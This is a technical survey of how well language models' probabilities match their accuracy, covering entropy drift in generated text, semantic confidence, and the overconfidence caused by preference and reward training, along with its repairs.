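On average, any imperfect model underestimates the log probability of sentences drawn from the true distribution. The average of ln(model's probability / true probability) over these sentences is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is negative unless the model matches the true distribution exactly. The informative results are how large the shortfall is, how much it grows for rare sentences, and where the missing probability goes.

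To find where that probability goes, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing up to 30 tokens. The model gave heavily damaged sentences too much probability, which agrees with Ott and colleagues' finding that translation models spread probability too widely. Each garbled string gets very little probability, but there are so many that together they can take a noticeable share of the total. The result comes from an artificial language, though, and models did better on versions of it with more varied text, so the size of the error may differ in English.

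### When the model continues its own text

All the tests of token calibration above used the true preceding text as context. During generation, the context includes the model's own tokens. An unlikely token can lead to text unlike anything in the training data, where the model's probabilities are less reliable, so one mistake can make others more likely.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman et al., 2019) measured this drift using entropy, the average of −ln p over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution. Cross-entropy is the same average over the tokens of real text. If the model's distribution matched that of real text, the two averages would be equal.

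The two averages differed. Raising e to the power of either average gives the number of equally likely next words that would be just as hard to predict. For GPT-2, this number was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own text, measured at the 700th word of more than 500 generated passages. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training or validation text, so the study used newspaper articles as the real text. The number was also higher on generated text for the three other models in the study, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

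Braverman and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the mismatch can be:

|cross-entropy − entropy per token| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε) / T)

Here T is the number of tokens, M is the size of the vocabulary and ε is the model's average excess loss per token, compared with a perfect model. The argument has three steps:

1. An excess of ε per token adds up to Tε over the whole text.
2. Pinsker's inequality turns this total into a limit of about √(2Tε) on how much the probabilities of whole texts can differ between the model and reality.
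3. The limit on the mismatch is this difference multiplied by the largest possible value of −ln p per token, which is about ln M. To keep that value finite, the proof first mixes a tiny amount of uniformly random text into the model's distribution.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln M is 10.8 nats, which is the highest possible entropy per token. If the excess loss is 0.0001 nats per token, the formula allows a mismatch of up to 1.5 nats over 100 tokens and 4.8 nats over 1,000. At an excess of 0.01 nats, it allows up to 15 nats over 100 tokens, which is more than the maximum, so the formula gives no useful limit. GPT-2's actual mismatch was about 0.95 nats.

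Braverman and colleagues give an example in which the large mismatch that the formula permits does occur. In it, a model writes perfectly, except that before each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. On real text, this lowers the probability of each correct word by only about 0.1%, which no ordinary calibration test would detect. Yet 63% of the 1,000-word texts the model generates will have turned into gibberish by the end.

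In theory, one can remove the mismatch by raising the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Braverman and colleagues prove that the best power makes the entropy match the cross-entropy without increasing the cross-entropy. Ordinary temperature applies a similar change to one token at a time and has no such guarantee. But the rescaling requires summing over all possible texts, and there are far too many to compute. Braverman and colleagues therefore tested a method that requires less computation. It uses predictions one word ahead to avoid words after which the next choice would be very uncertain. On a small model of an older design, this method lowered the effective number of next words in long generated texts by almost 20.

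### Entropy calibration in larger models

Later work tested whether larger models still have this problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, define a model as entropy calibrated if

average of −ln p(text the model generates) = average of −ln p(text people wrote)

This condition is weaker than ordinary calibration in one respect, because it concerns only the overall average, while ordinary calibration must hold separately at each level of confidence. Too much entropy on some prompts can therefore cancel out too little on others.

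The main tests used base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. It received the prompt and the first 128 tokens of a human text, then generated up to 1,024 more. There were 5,000 examples of each kind of text.

The loss on human text stayed constant or fell slightly from one position to the next, but entropy rose steadily on the models' own text. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for Wikipedia passages and stories, and more slowly in larger models for code.

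Cao and colleagues summarise the effect of size with a scaling exponent b, where the mismatch is proportional to size raised to the power b. An exponent of zero means size makes no difference. The table gives approximate values for the older families (Llama 2 and Pythia) and the newer ones (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), and a theoretical prediction.

| Text | Older families | Newer families | Prediction |
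|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.0 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Stories | 0.0 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | −0.2 | −0.35 | −0.33 |

A model with ten times as many parameters has about 26% less mismatch at an exponent of −0.13 and 55% less at −0.35. Progress on ordinary text is therefore very slow. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the mismatch to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

The prediction comes from a simplified model of rare tokens. Suppose that a language model generates sensible text until it happens to produce a token that it saw only once in training. It doesn't know how to continue from there, so its entropy jumps and stays high. If the chance of this is q at each step and the jump is C, the average entropy after t steps is roughly

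H_t ≈ H_0 + q × t × C

as long as q × t is small. The average rises with length, although each individual text either stays normal or derails, much as in the example by Braverman and colleagues.

More training data lowers q only slowly, because a larger dataset also contains new rare tokens. In many languages, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to 1/rankᵅ, where the most common word has rank 1. With m training tokens, the probability of producing a token seen only once is then proportional to

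m^(1/α − 1)

For α = 1, the exponent is zero, so more data hardly helps. For α = 1.5, it is −1/3. Cao and colleagues measured α at about 0.9 for Wikipedia, 1.1 for stories and 1.5 for code. The table shows the predictions based on these values.

The match is encouraging but rests on three datasets. The theory is about the amount of training data, while the measurements compare parameter counts, so the comparison assumes that both grow together. The theory also can't explain why newer model families improve faster on the same text. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in the training data are the cause, but they could not check because most developers have not published the details. Real models don't usually derail after a single rare token, so the theory is more plausible if "token" stands for any unusual idea or phrase that appears only once in a model's training data.

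### Too little entropy after instruction tuning

Users rarely see this drift because chat systems usually lower the temperature or exclude improbable tokens, and most have had post-training. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced entropy, which made the model's own text more stable. It also increased the loss on human text, meaning that the model's probabilities described human writing less accurately.

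Instruction tuning generally had the same two effects. In the largest models, tuning lowered entropy too far, so the error was the opposite of that in base models. In the Llama 3 family, tuning seemed to increase the mismatch instead, but Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with how their software split text into tokens.

They also prove that a model's entropy can be corrected without raising its loss on human text, if another model can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each possible next token. Their procedure is too slow to use, but Ahmed and Singh (2026) developed a practical method based on the same principle in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*. At each step, it estimates the entropy of the next several tokens for only a few candidate tokens and adjusts the candidates' probabilities accordingly. The resulting text had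 entropy close to that of real text, and an AI judge preferred the method's stories and summaries to those from common sampling methods.

### Entropy calibration does not measure correctness

Like next-token calibration, entropy calibration concerns how closely a model's text resembles human text, not whether its statements are true. A model could give only correct answers and still have far too little entropy because it uses only a few stock phrases.

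In the sample texts that Cao and colleagues print, high-entropy passages were incoherent, and low-entropy ones were repetitive or copied from the training data. One low-entropy passage about a Japanese battleship dates the outbreak of the Second World War to 1941, then describes an event in late 1940 as happening after the war began. The model was confident about the wording of this self-contradictory passage, with an entropy of only 0.8 nats per token.

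Entropy can still affect correctness indirectly, since a model that drifts into gibberish won't finish a calculation. Ahmed and Singh report that their method also beat the other sampling methods on school mathematics problems. But an entropy mismatch over 1,000 tokens of a story gives little information about confidence in a short factual answer, where the model has few tokens in which to drift.

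## Confidence in a meaning, summed over its wordings

In the France example, the string "Paris" has a probability of 0.45, but the model answers Paris in some form with a probability of 0.90. A tester can estimate this total by asking the model the same question many times and grouping the answers that mean the same thing. The largest group's share of the answers is the model's semantic confidence. If 45 of 50 sampled answers name Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.90.

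The probability of an answer letter is a special case in which each group contains only one string, a single token. The group's share is then that token's probability, which the tester can read from the model's output without sampling.

For longer answers, semantic confidence still depends on the token probabilities, because the share of samples with a given meaning approaches the total probability of the strings that express it as more samples are drawn. Grouping answers by meaning combines the probability split among different wordings, but it does not correct errors in the token probabilities.

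### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled and grouped answers in this way, but summarised the groups by their entropy instead of the largest share:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings. In the France example, the entropy over strings is 1.26 nats if we count all the wrong answers as one string, even though the model is quite sure of its answer. The entropy over meanings is only 0.33 nats.

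*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure to find confabulations, which it defines as wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one attempt and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on another. The method groups two answers together if each implies the other, according to a language model or a smaller network trained to detect implication.

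With ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of post-trained models and tasks. Entropy over ungrouped, length-normalised answers averaged 0.691, and a version of P(True) averaged 0.698. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in stronger models.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ in what they mention without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each one several times. Variation in these answers indicated false claims better than GPT-4's own judgment of whether each claim was likely to be true.

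These tests measured discrimination, not calibration. Entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted before it can be compared with accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses e to the power of minus the entropy, which gives 0.72 for the France example, where the largest group's share is 0.90. The converted value equals the largest share if all groups are the same size, and is lower otherwise. The two measures can therefore differ in calibration even when they come from the same samples.

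### One definition for strings, meanings and letters

Nakkiran and colleagues set out to explain when semantic confidence should be calibrated. They begin with a function B that assigns each answer to a class, given the question x. They call it a collapsing function because it can collapse many strings into one class. The model's probability for class k is the total probability of the strings in it:

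π(k | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all answers y with B(x, y) = k

A model is B-confidence-calibrated if, for every value c, the reference answer falls in the model's most probable class for a fraction c of the questions where that class has probability c.

The choice of B determines which event the probability refers to. If B puts every string in its own class, the definition compares the probability of the most likely string with how often that exact string is in the answer key. If B groups answers by meaning, the definition compares semantic confidence with how often the most common answer is right. A model can be calibrated for one choice of B and miscalibrated for another.

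### Why training might calibrate meanings

Pre-training never groups answers by meaning, so it is surprising that it should produce calibrated semantic confidence. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose has three parts, of which they fully prove only the first:

1. A model is B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no rescaling of its most probable class would lower its loss.
2. Pre-training leaves few reductions in loss that the model could easily learn.
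3. Such a rescaling is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution over classes before it starts to write.

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. If we multiply the probability of every string in the top class by 0.64 and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the confidence falls to 0.6, and the wordings within the class keep their relative probabilities. The loss falls by an average of 0.023 nats per question, as in the single-token example.

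The theorem covers all corrections of this kind, including those that lower some confidences and raise others. It holds for any function B and any distribution of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models that are not perfectly calibrated. This version implies that if a model's confidence is off by 0.10 on average, some correction would lower its cross-entropy loss by at least 0.02 nats per question.

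**Easy gains.** This is the assumption behind the argument for single tokens, applied to whole answers, and it remains a conjecture for real models.

**Predicting the answer in advance.** A language model can't rescale whole answers directly, because it outputs one token at a time. It would have to adjust each token's probability so that the finished answers come out right. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment:

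new token probability ∝ old token probability × [1 + (s − 1) × g]

Here s is the factor for the top class, and g is the probability that the answer ends up in that class if it continues with this token. Suppose the top class is Paris, with a confidence of 0.7, and s is 0.64. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it is "Lyon", g is 0 and the factor is 1, so the token's probability is unchanged before the rescaling. If it is "The", the answer is still open, and if g is 0.7, the factor is 0.75.

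To apply this formula, the network needs its semantic confidence before the first token, which determines s, and the value of g for each possible next token. The proof shows that a small added circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from this information, but not that training would find such a circuit.

The condition holds automatically when the answer is a single letter. The distribution over answers is then the next-token distribution, which the network computes before it writes anything, and g is 1 for the top letter and 0 for the others. A short factual answer meets the condition nearly as easily if the network computes the answer, such as Paris, before it selects a wording. But a model that solves a mathematics problem step by step usually can't predict at the first word of its working how often it will reach each final answer, because it generally needs the working to find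 the answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues reduce the argument to a heuristic prediction that a base model should be calibrated for a grouping if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the groups. This condition doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a tester can check it without an answer key.

The prediction applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, as a possible exception, though the largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested was well calibrated on the version with lettered answer choices. The argument also covers only the most common answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over meanings would require so many corrections that a model probably couldn't learn them all.

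### Results for base models

To test the prediction, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets:

- GSM8K, with school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly with competition mathematics
- TriviaQA, with trivia
- SimpleQA, with factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

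Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. Only the mathematics sets used the reasoning style. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. A simple program extracted the final result from most mathematics answers. For full-sentence answers and all answers to factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reduced each answer to its core. For factual questions, it also judged which answers matched, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" could be grouped together.

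Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. The table shows the calibration error for three sizes of Qwen3 on the competition problems. The error is a smoothed form of ECE and has a similar scale.

| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Post-trained, phrase | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
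| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The comparison between phrases and sentences is the most relevant to the effect of wording. The prompt's example sentences varied in structure to encourage the models to word the same answer in different ways. This must have spread their probability over many more strings, but the base models' calibration error stayed between 0.017 and 0.031.

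Answers of several tokens can therefore be about as well calibrated as answer letters, provided that confidence is measured for a meaning rather than for one exact wording. Much of the reason calibration looks worse at the sequence level than at the token level is that the probability of one wording is used as the confidence in an answer. Length alone doesn't prevent calibration, at least for answers no longer than a sentence.

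Few models can solve competition problems without working through the steps, so good calibration on these problems probably means mostly that the models had low confidence in answers that were usually wrong. TriviaQA is a better test of high confidences, and the base models were well calibrated on it too.

### Post-trained models

The table shows much larger errors for the post-trained models. An overconfident model can have an error of 0.94 only if its average confidence is at least 0.94 and at most 6% of its answers count as right. The prompt may partly explain such an extreme value. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their working even when asked for a single word. The researchers excluded these longer responses, so the remaining answers may be unrepresentative.

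A comparison of three related models gives cleaner evidence about the cause. Other developers had further trained the base model, Mistral-7B, on example responses to instructions, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pre-training. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models preferred. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the two earlier models were better calibrated.

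This is what the theory predicts, since only cross-entropy ties a model's loss to its calibration. It also shows that learning to follow instructions doesn't have to ruin semantic calibration. But the result comes from a single family of small models. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas in the November 2025 version they attributed it to reinforcement learning. The Mistral result fits neither description exactly, because DPO is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense and the first stage is a form of instruction tuning.

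Recent commercial models are also overconfident by this measure. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 answers to each question from five of them. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. Across the five models, the ECE on SimpleQA ranged from 0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 0.51 for Mistral Large. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. The models evidently gave the same wrong answer nearly all 50 times on many questions.

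At least one post-trained model is an exception. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency of the most common answer was roughly equal to its accuracy. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, but it doesn't rule it out.

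### Step-by-step answers

Base models lost their calibration when they worked through a problem before answering, with the error in the table rising from about 0.02 to more than 0.20. The mathematics itself can't be the cause, because the same models were well calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately.

The base models were underconfident, although overconfidence is the more familiar failure. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that on school mathematics the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to 20 different wrong answers. The semantic confidence is then 0.6, which is far too low if the most common answer is right on nearly every problem like this.

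The post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, but overconfident on the competition problems. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration in these cases, nor does it predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

### Testing whether a model can foresee its answers

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed condition directly. They trained each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its own final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. For step-by-step answers, the model had to skip the working and output the result it would have reached. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original network, so a model could succeed only if the prediction was easy to learn.

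The training data were the 50 answers that the original model had given to each question, whether right or wrong. The best possible predictor would have a loss equal to the semantic entropy of those answers, since that much of the variation is random. The researchers therefore measured how far each adapter's loss exceeded the semantic entropy on held-out questions.

Five models, each tested with three answer styles, gave 15 results. The original model was well calibrated where the excess loss was small. The excess loss and the calibration error were both high for step-by-step answers and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it answered in sentences.

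Most of this pattern repeats the difference between step-by-step and immediate answers, which could have other causes. The small model's sentences are better evidence because they contained no reasoning. The model had trouble predicting the meaning of its own sentences and was poorly calibrated, as the theory suggests. Still, this is one result from one model family on one set of problems.

### How many samples, and which ones

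Sampling 50 answers takes about 50 times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them may require further calls to a language model. Nakkiran and colleagues list this computation as a limit on practical use. Fewer samples may be enough. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number from 5 to 25 for a Llama model and found that calibration improved little beyond about 10. The AUROC hardly changed.

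Small samples also make confidence look too high. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, one will usually appear more often by chance, and its share of the samples averages 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50. For an obscure birthday, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Some date will almost certainly appear at least twice among 50 samples, which gives a semantic confidence of at least 0.04 when the true value is below 0.003.

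Wang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the most common answer in one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This can make the confidence slightly too low, because the most common answer in the first half may not be the most probable one. The held-out method lowered ECE for all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. The bias is therefore far too small to explain the overconfidence of the commercial models.

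### Which answers count as the same

Semantic confidence depends on the rule for grouping answers, and even small differences in the rule can affect it. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method put these answers in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, although the distinction probably didn't matter for this question.

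A more lenient rule can instead make the confidence depend on the order of the samples. A judge might accept "1998" as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", even though the two exact dates contradict each other. In the procedure that Yu and colleagues take from Farquhar and colleagues, each answer joins the first group whose first member it matches. If "1998" comes first, the three answers can all join one group. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 May 1998" starts a separate group.

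Splitting one meaning into several groups makes the confidence too low, and merging different answers makes it too high. Mathematics answers are easier to group, because a program can compare two numbers. Base models are well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia, which suggests that their good calibration doesn't depend entirely on a language model's judgements about which answers mean the same thing.

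### Confidence in the most common answer

Semantic confidence describes the most common answer, which may differ from the answer a user receives. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its semantic confidence is 0.7 on each question in a set. A user who samples one answer per question gets the most common answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right 70% of the time, which contributes 0.49 to the accuracy. On the 30% of questions where the most common answer is wrong, the right answer can have a share of at most 0.3, which adds at most 0.09. The sampled answers are therefore right between 49% and 58% of the time, which is below the semantic confidence of 70%.

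The reverse happens with the step-by-step solutions. If the most common answer is always right but has a share of only 0.6, a randomly chosen solution is right 60% of the time. A confidence of 0.6 would then be well calibrated for single solutions but much too low for the most common answer.

A system that uses semantic confidence should therefore output an answer from the largest group. Lamb and colleagues found that this also helped discrimination. Semantic entropy generally had a higher AUROC when the judged answer came from the most confident group than when the model generated it separately by always choosing the most probable next token, as earlier work had often done.

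### Adjusting one temperature

Fitting a single temperature can correct part of the error in post-trained models. Lamb and colleagues tested post-trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three short-answer question sets. They fitted one temperature per model and question set on examples with known answers, using only the model's token probabilities for those answers. They then sampled ten answers per question at that temperature and grouped them by meaning.

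The fitted temperature improved semantic calibration overall, compared with the fixed values of 1 and 0.5 from earlier studies. It also improved discrimination, which the table reports for Qwen as the AUROC of semantic entropy. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to recall facts, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer.

| Temperature | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
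|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| Fitted | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

Temperature can improve the ranking of answers because it changes agreement more on some questions than on others. On SQuAD, where the models were already well calibrated, the main benefit was better discrimination.

More flexible corrections did worse, including adaptive temperature scaling, which used an extra network layer to choose a temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues argue that such methods become fitted to filler words, which are frequent but contribute little to the meaning. A single temperature has to suit the whole answer. The result shows that improving token probabilities can improve confidence in meanings, but it applies to short answers that are clearly right or wrong. All the models were post-trained, so the result doesn't show that base models need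 the same correction.

### Training for agreement

Developers can also train a model so that agreement between its answers becomes a better sign of correctness. The usual reward for correct answers doesn't do this directly, because every wrong answer gets zero whether or not the model keeps repeating it. Yu and colleagues add a second reward, which in simplified form is

reward = share of the other answers that agree, if the answer is right
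reward = 1 − that share, if the answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, and five of them are wrong in the same way. Each of those five agrees with four of the other seven and gets a reward of 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. If the five wrong answers were all different, each would get 1. The reward therefore encourages the model to vary its wrong answers and repeat its right ones.

With confidence derived from semantic entropy, models trained with this method on 10,000 questions had a lower average ECE than the original models in all three model families. The averages cover four question sets, three of which were not used in training.

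| Model family | Original | Reward for correctness only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Rewarding correctness alone made little difference to calibration here, so the improvement came from the added reward. Outside the training set, accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. The models learned few new answers but repeated their wrong ones less consistently.

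## What post-training does to answer probabilities

During pre-training, a model lowers its loss by spreading probability over several answers when it can't predict which is right. Training on rewards or preferences removes that incentive and can make the model put almost all its probability on an answer that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

### Why rewards favour certainty

Suppose many questions look alike to a model, each with possible answers A and B, and A is right for 60% of the questions. If the model gives A a probability of q, cross-entropy is lowest at the true frequency, q = 0.6, as with single tokens. At q = 0.99 it is nearly three times as high, because the loss is very large on the questions where B is right.

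Now suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is 0.52 at q = 0.6 and 0.60 at q = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time. The model then has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.40. If A were right only 51% of the time, the best value of q would still be 1.

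*Know When You're Wrong* argues that PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, move probability towards answers that score better than average with each update. Over many updates, even a slight advantage in score can bring an answer's probability close to 1. Common scoring rules add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

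DPO has no explicit reward, but it can have a similar effect. It trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with the loss

−ln σ(m)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The margin m measures how much more the training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. A margin of 1 costs 0.313 and a margin of 5 costs 0.007. If each pair comes with a single verdict, a larger margin always lowers the loss, even if 30 people in 100 would have chosen the other response.

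*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "preference collapse", in which the model favours one response more strongly than people do. The paper argues that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

### Early evidence

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. The RLHF model looked very poorly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations.

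GPT-4 showed a similar pattern a year later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Yet Xiao and colleagues cite GPT-4 as an early case of RLHF damaging calibration. If accuracy hardly changed, the damage must have come mainly from a change in confidence, not lost knowledge.

In a broader comparison, *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and their chat versions on seven tasks. Every chat model had a higher average ECE than its base model. In larger models the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained. Five worked examples in the prompt greatly improved the base models' calibration but made little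 difference to the chat models'.

He and colleagues explain this by splitting the probability of an answer letter into two factors:

P(letter) = P(letter, given that the model answers with a letter) × P(the model answers with a letter)

Worked examples mostly raise the second factor, because they show a base model which format to use. Ideally, post-training would do the same and leave the first factor unchanged. In the 7-billion-parameter models, however, every stage of post-training also raised confidence in the chosen answer, whether or not accuracy improved.

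The second factor can hide information that the model still has. *Know When You're Wrong* tested the post-trained Gemma 3 4B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The raw probability of the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.457, worse than chance. Dividing by the total probability of the permitted answers raised it to 0.788. For GLM-4 9B, the same step made almost no difference on average over seven tasks, so how much format matters depends on the model.

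### What a single temperature can repair

A temperature contains no information about particular questions, so if one temperature can repair a model's calibration on three evaluations, the scores must still have contained much of the information about which answers were likely to be right. The training had apparently exaggerated the differences between scores but left their pattern mostly intact. Kadavath and colleagues mention a related result from earlier work, in which RLHF models had about the same gender bias as a base model at a lower temperature.

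A simple calculation shows how reward training can act like a lower temperature. RLHF often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With two possible answers, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + d / β

Here q₀ is the starting probability of the better answer, q is its final probability, d is the difference in expected reward between the two answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is calibrated and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then d = 2q₀ − 1. The table uses β = 1/3.

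| Starting probability | After reward training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The temperature nearly restores the original values because the reward adds most to the answers that were already most probable. β was chosen to make 2.5 fit, so the example shows only that this mechanism is possible.

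Adjusting the temperature repairs calibration less well if the reward also depends on something other than correctness. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right and both start with a probability of 0.60, but human raters like the style of one, which adds 3 to its log odds. Its probability rises to 0.97 while the other stays at 0.60. Changing the temperature can make the two equal again only by flattening every probability to 0.5.

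Post-training can also completely erase the difference in probability between more and less reliable answers. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 both to answers that are right 90% of the time and to answers that are right 60% of the time, any rescaling will give both groups the same new probability. If the groups are the same size, changing 0.99 to 0.75 would make the ECE zero but leave the AUROC at 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

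The right temperature can also differ between kinds of questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for four post-trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved for two of the models and got worse for the other two.

### Which stage does the damage

Some developers publish a model after each stage of post-training, so the stages can be compared. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares them for a version of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. ECE was 14.9% after supervised training on example responses, 25.1% after DPO, and 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The large increase came with DPO, as in the Mistral-7B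 comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues.

Supervised training can also harm calibration, although it uses the same loss as pre-training. Cross-entropy calibrates a model to the text it trains on. Example responses usually come from people or models that know the answer, so a model that imitates them may learn to answer with the confidence of someone better informed. This would explain an ECE of 14.9% before any preference training, but Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

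In one experiment, DPO had little effect on calibration error. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 3 4B on five datasets, first with supervised examples and then with DPO. ECE was already between 22% and 28% after the supervised stage. DPO changed it by less than 2.5 percentage points on every dataset and lowered it on one. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a label, which may have made them confident regardless of the training method.

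Some post-trained models are well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* reports ECEs for GLM-4 9B of 0.025 on CommonsenseQA and 0.016 on HellaSwag, as low as those of good base models. Xiao and colleagues found that the official post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration, and left it out of their study because they wanted poorly calibrated models to repair. Their results therefore can't show how often post-training harms calibration.

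Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-trained models are significantly more confident in the same answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If the base model is well calibrated, its confidence can serve as a target for the post-trained model. Luo and colleagues use this idea to fit a temperature without an answer key. Simply choosing the temperature that best matches the two models' probabilities over a set of questions makes the post-trained model underconfident.

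This happens because of questions on which the models disagree. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, while the post-trained model chooses B. The 0.2 is the base model's confidence in B, and it may understate how likely the post-trained model is to be right. Luo and colleagues prove that when the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than an equal share, which is 0.25 with four options, the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite. Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only to questions on which both models choose the same answer.

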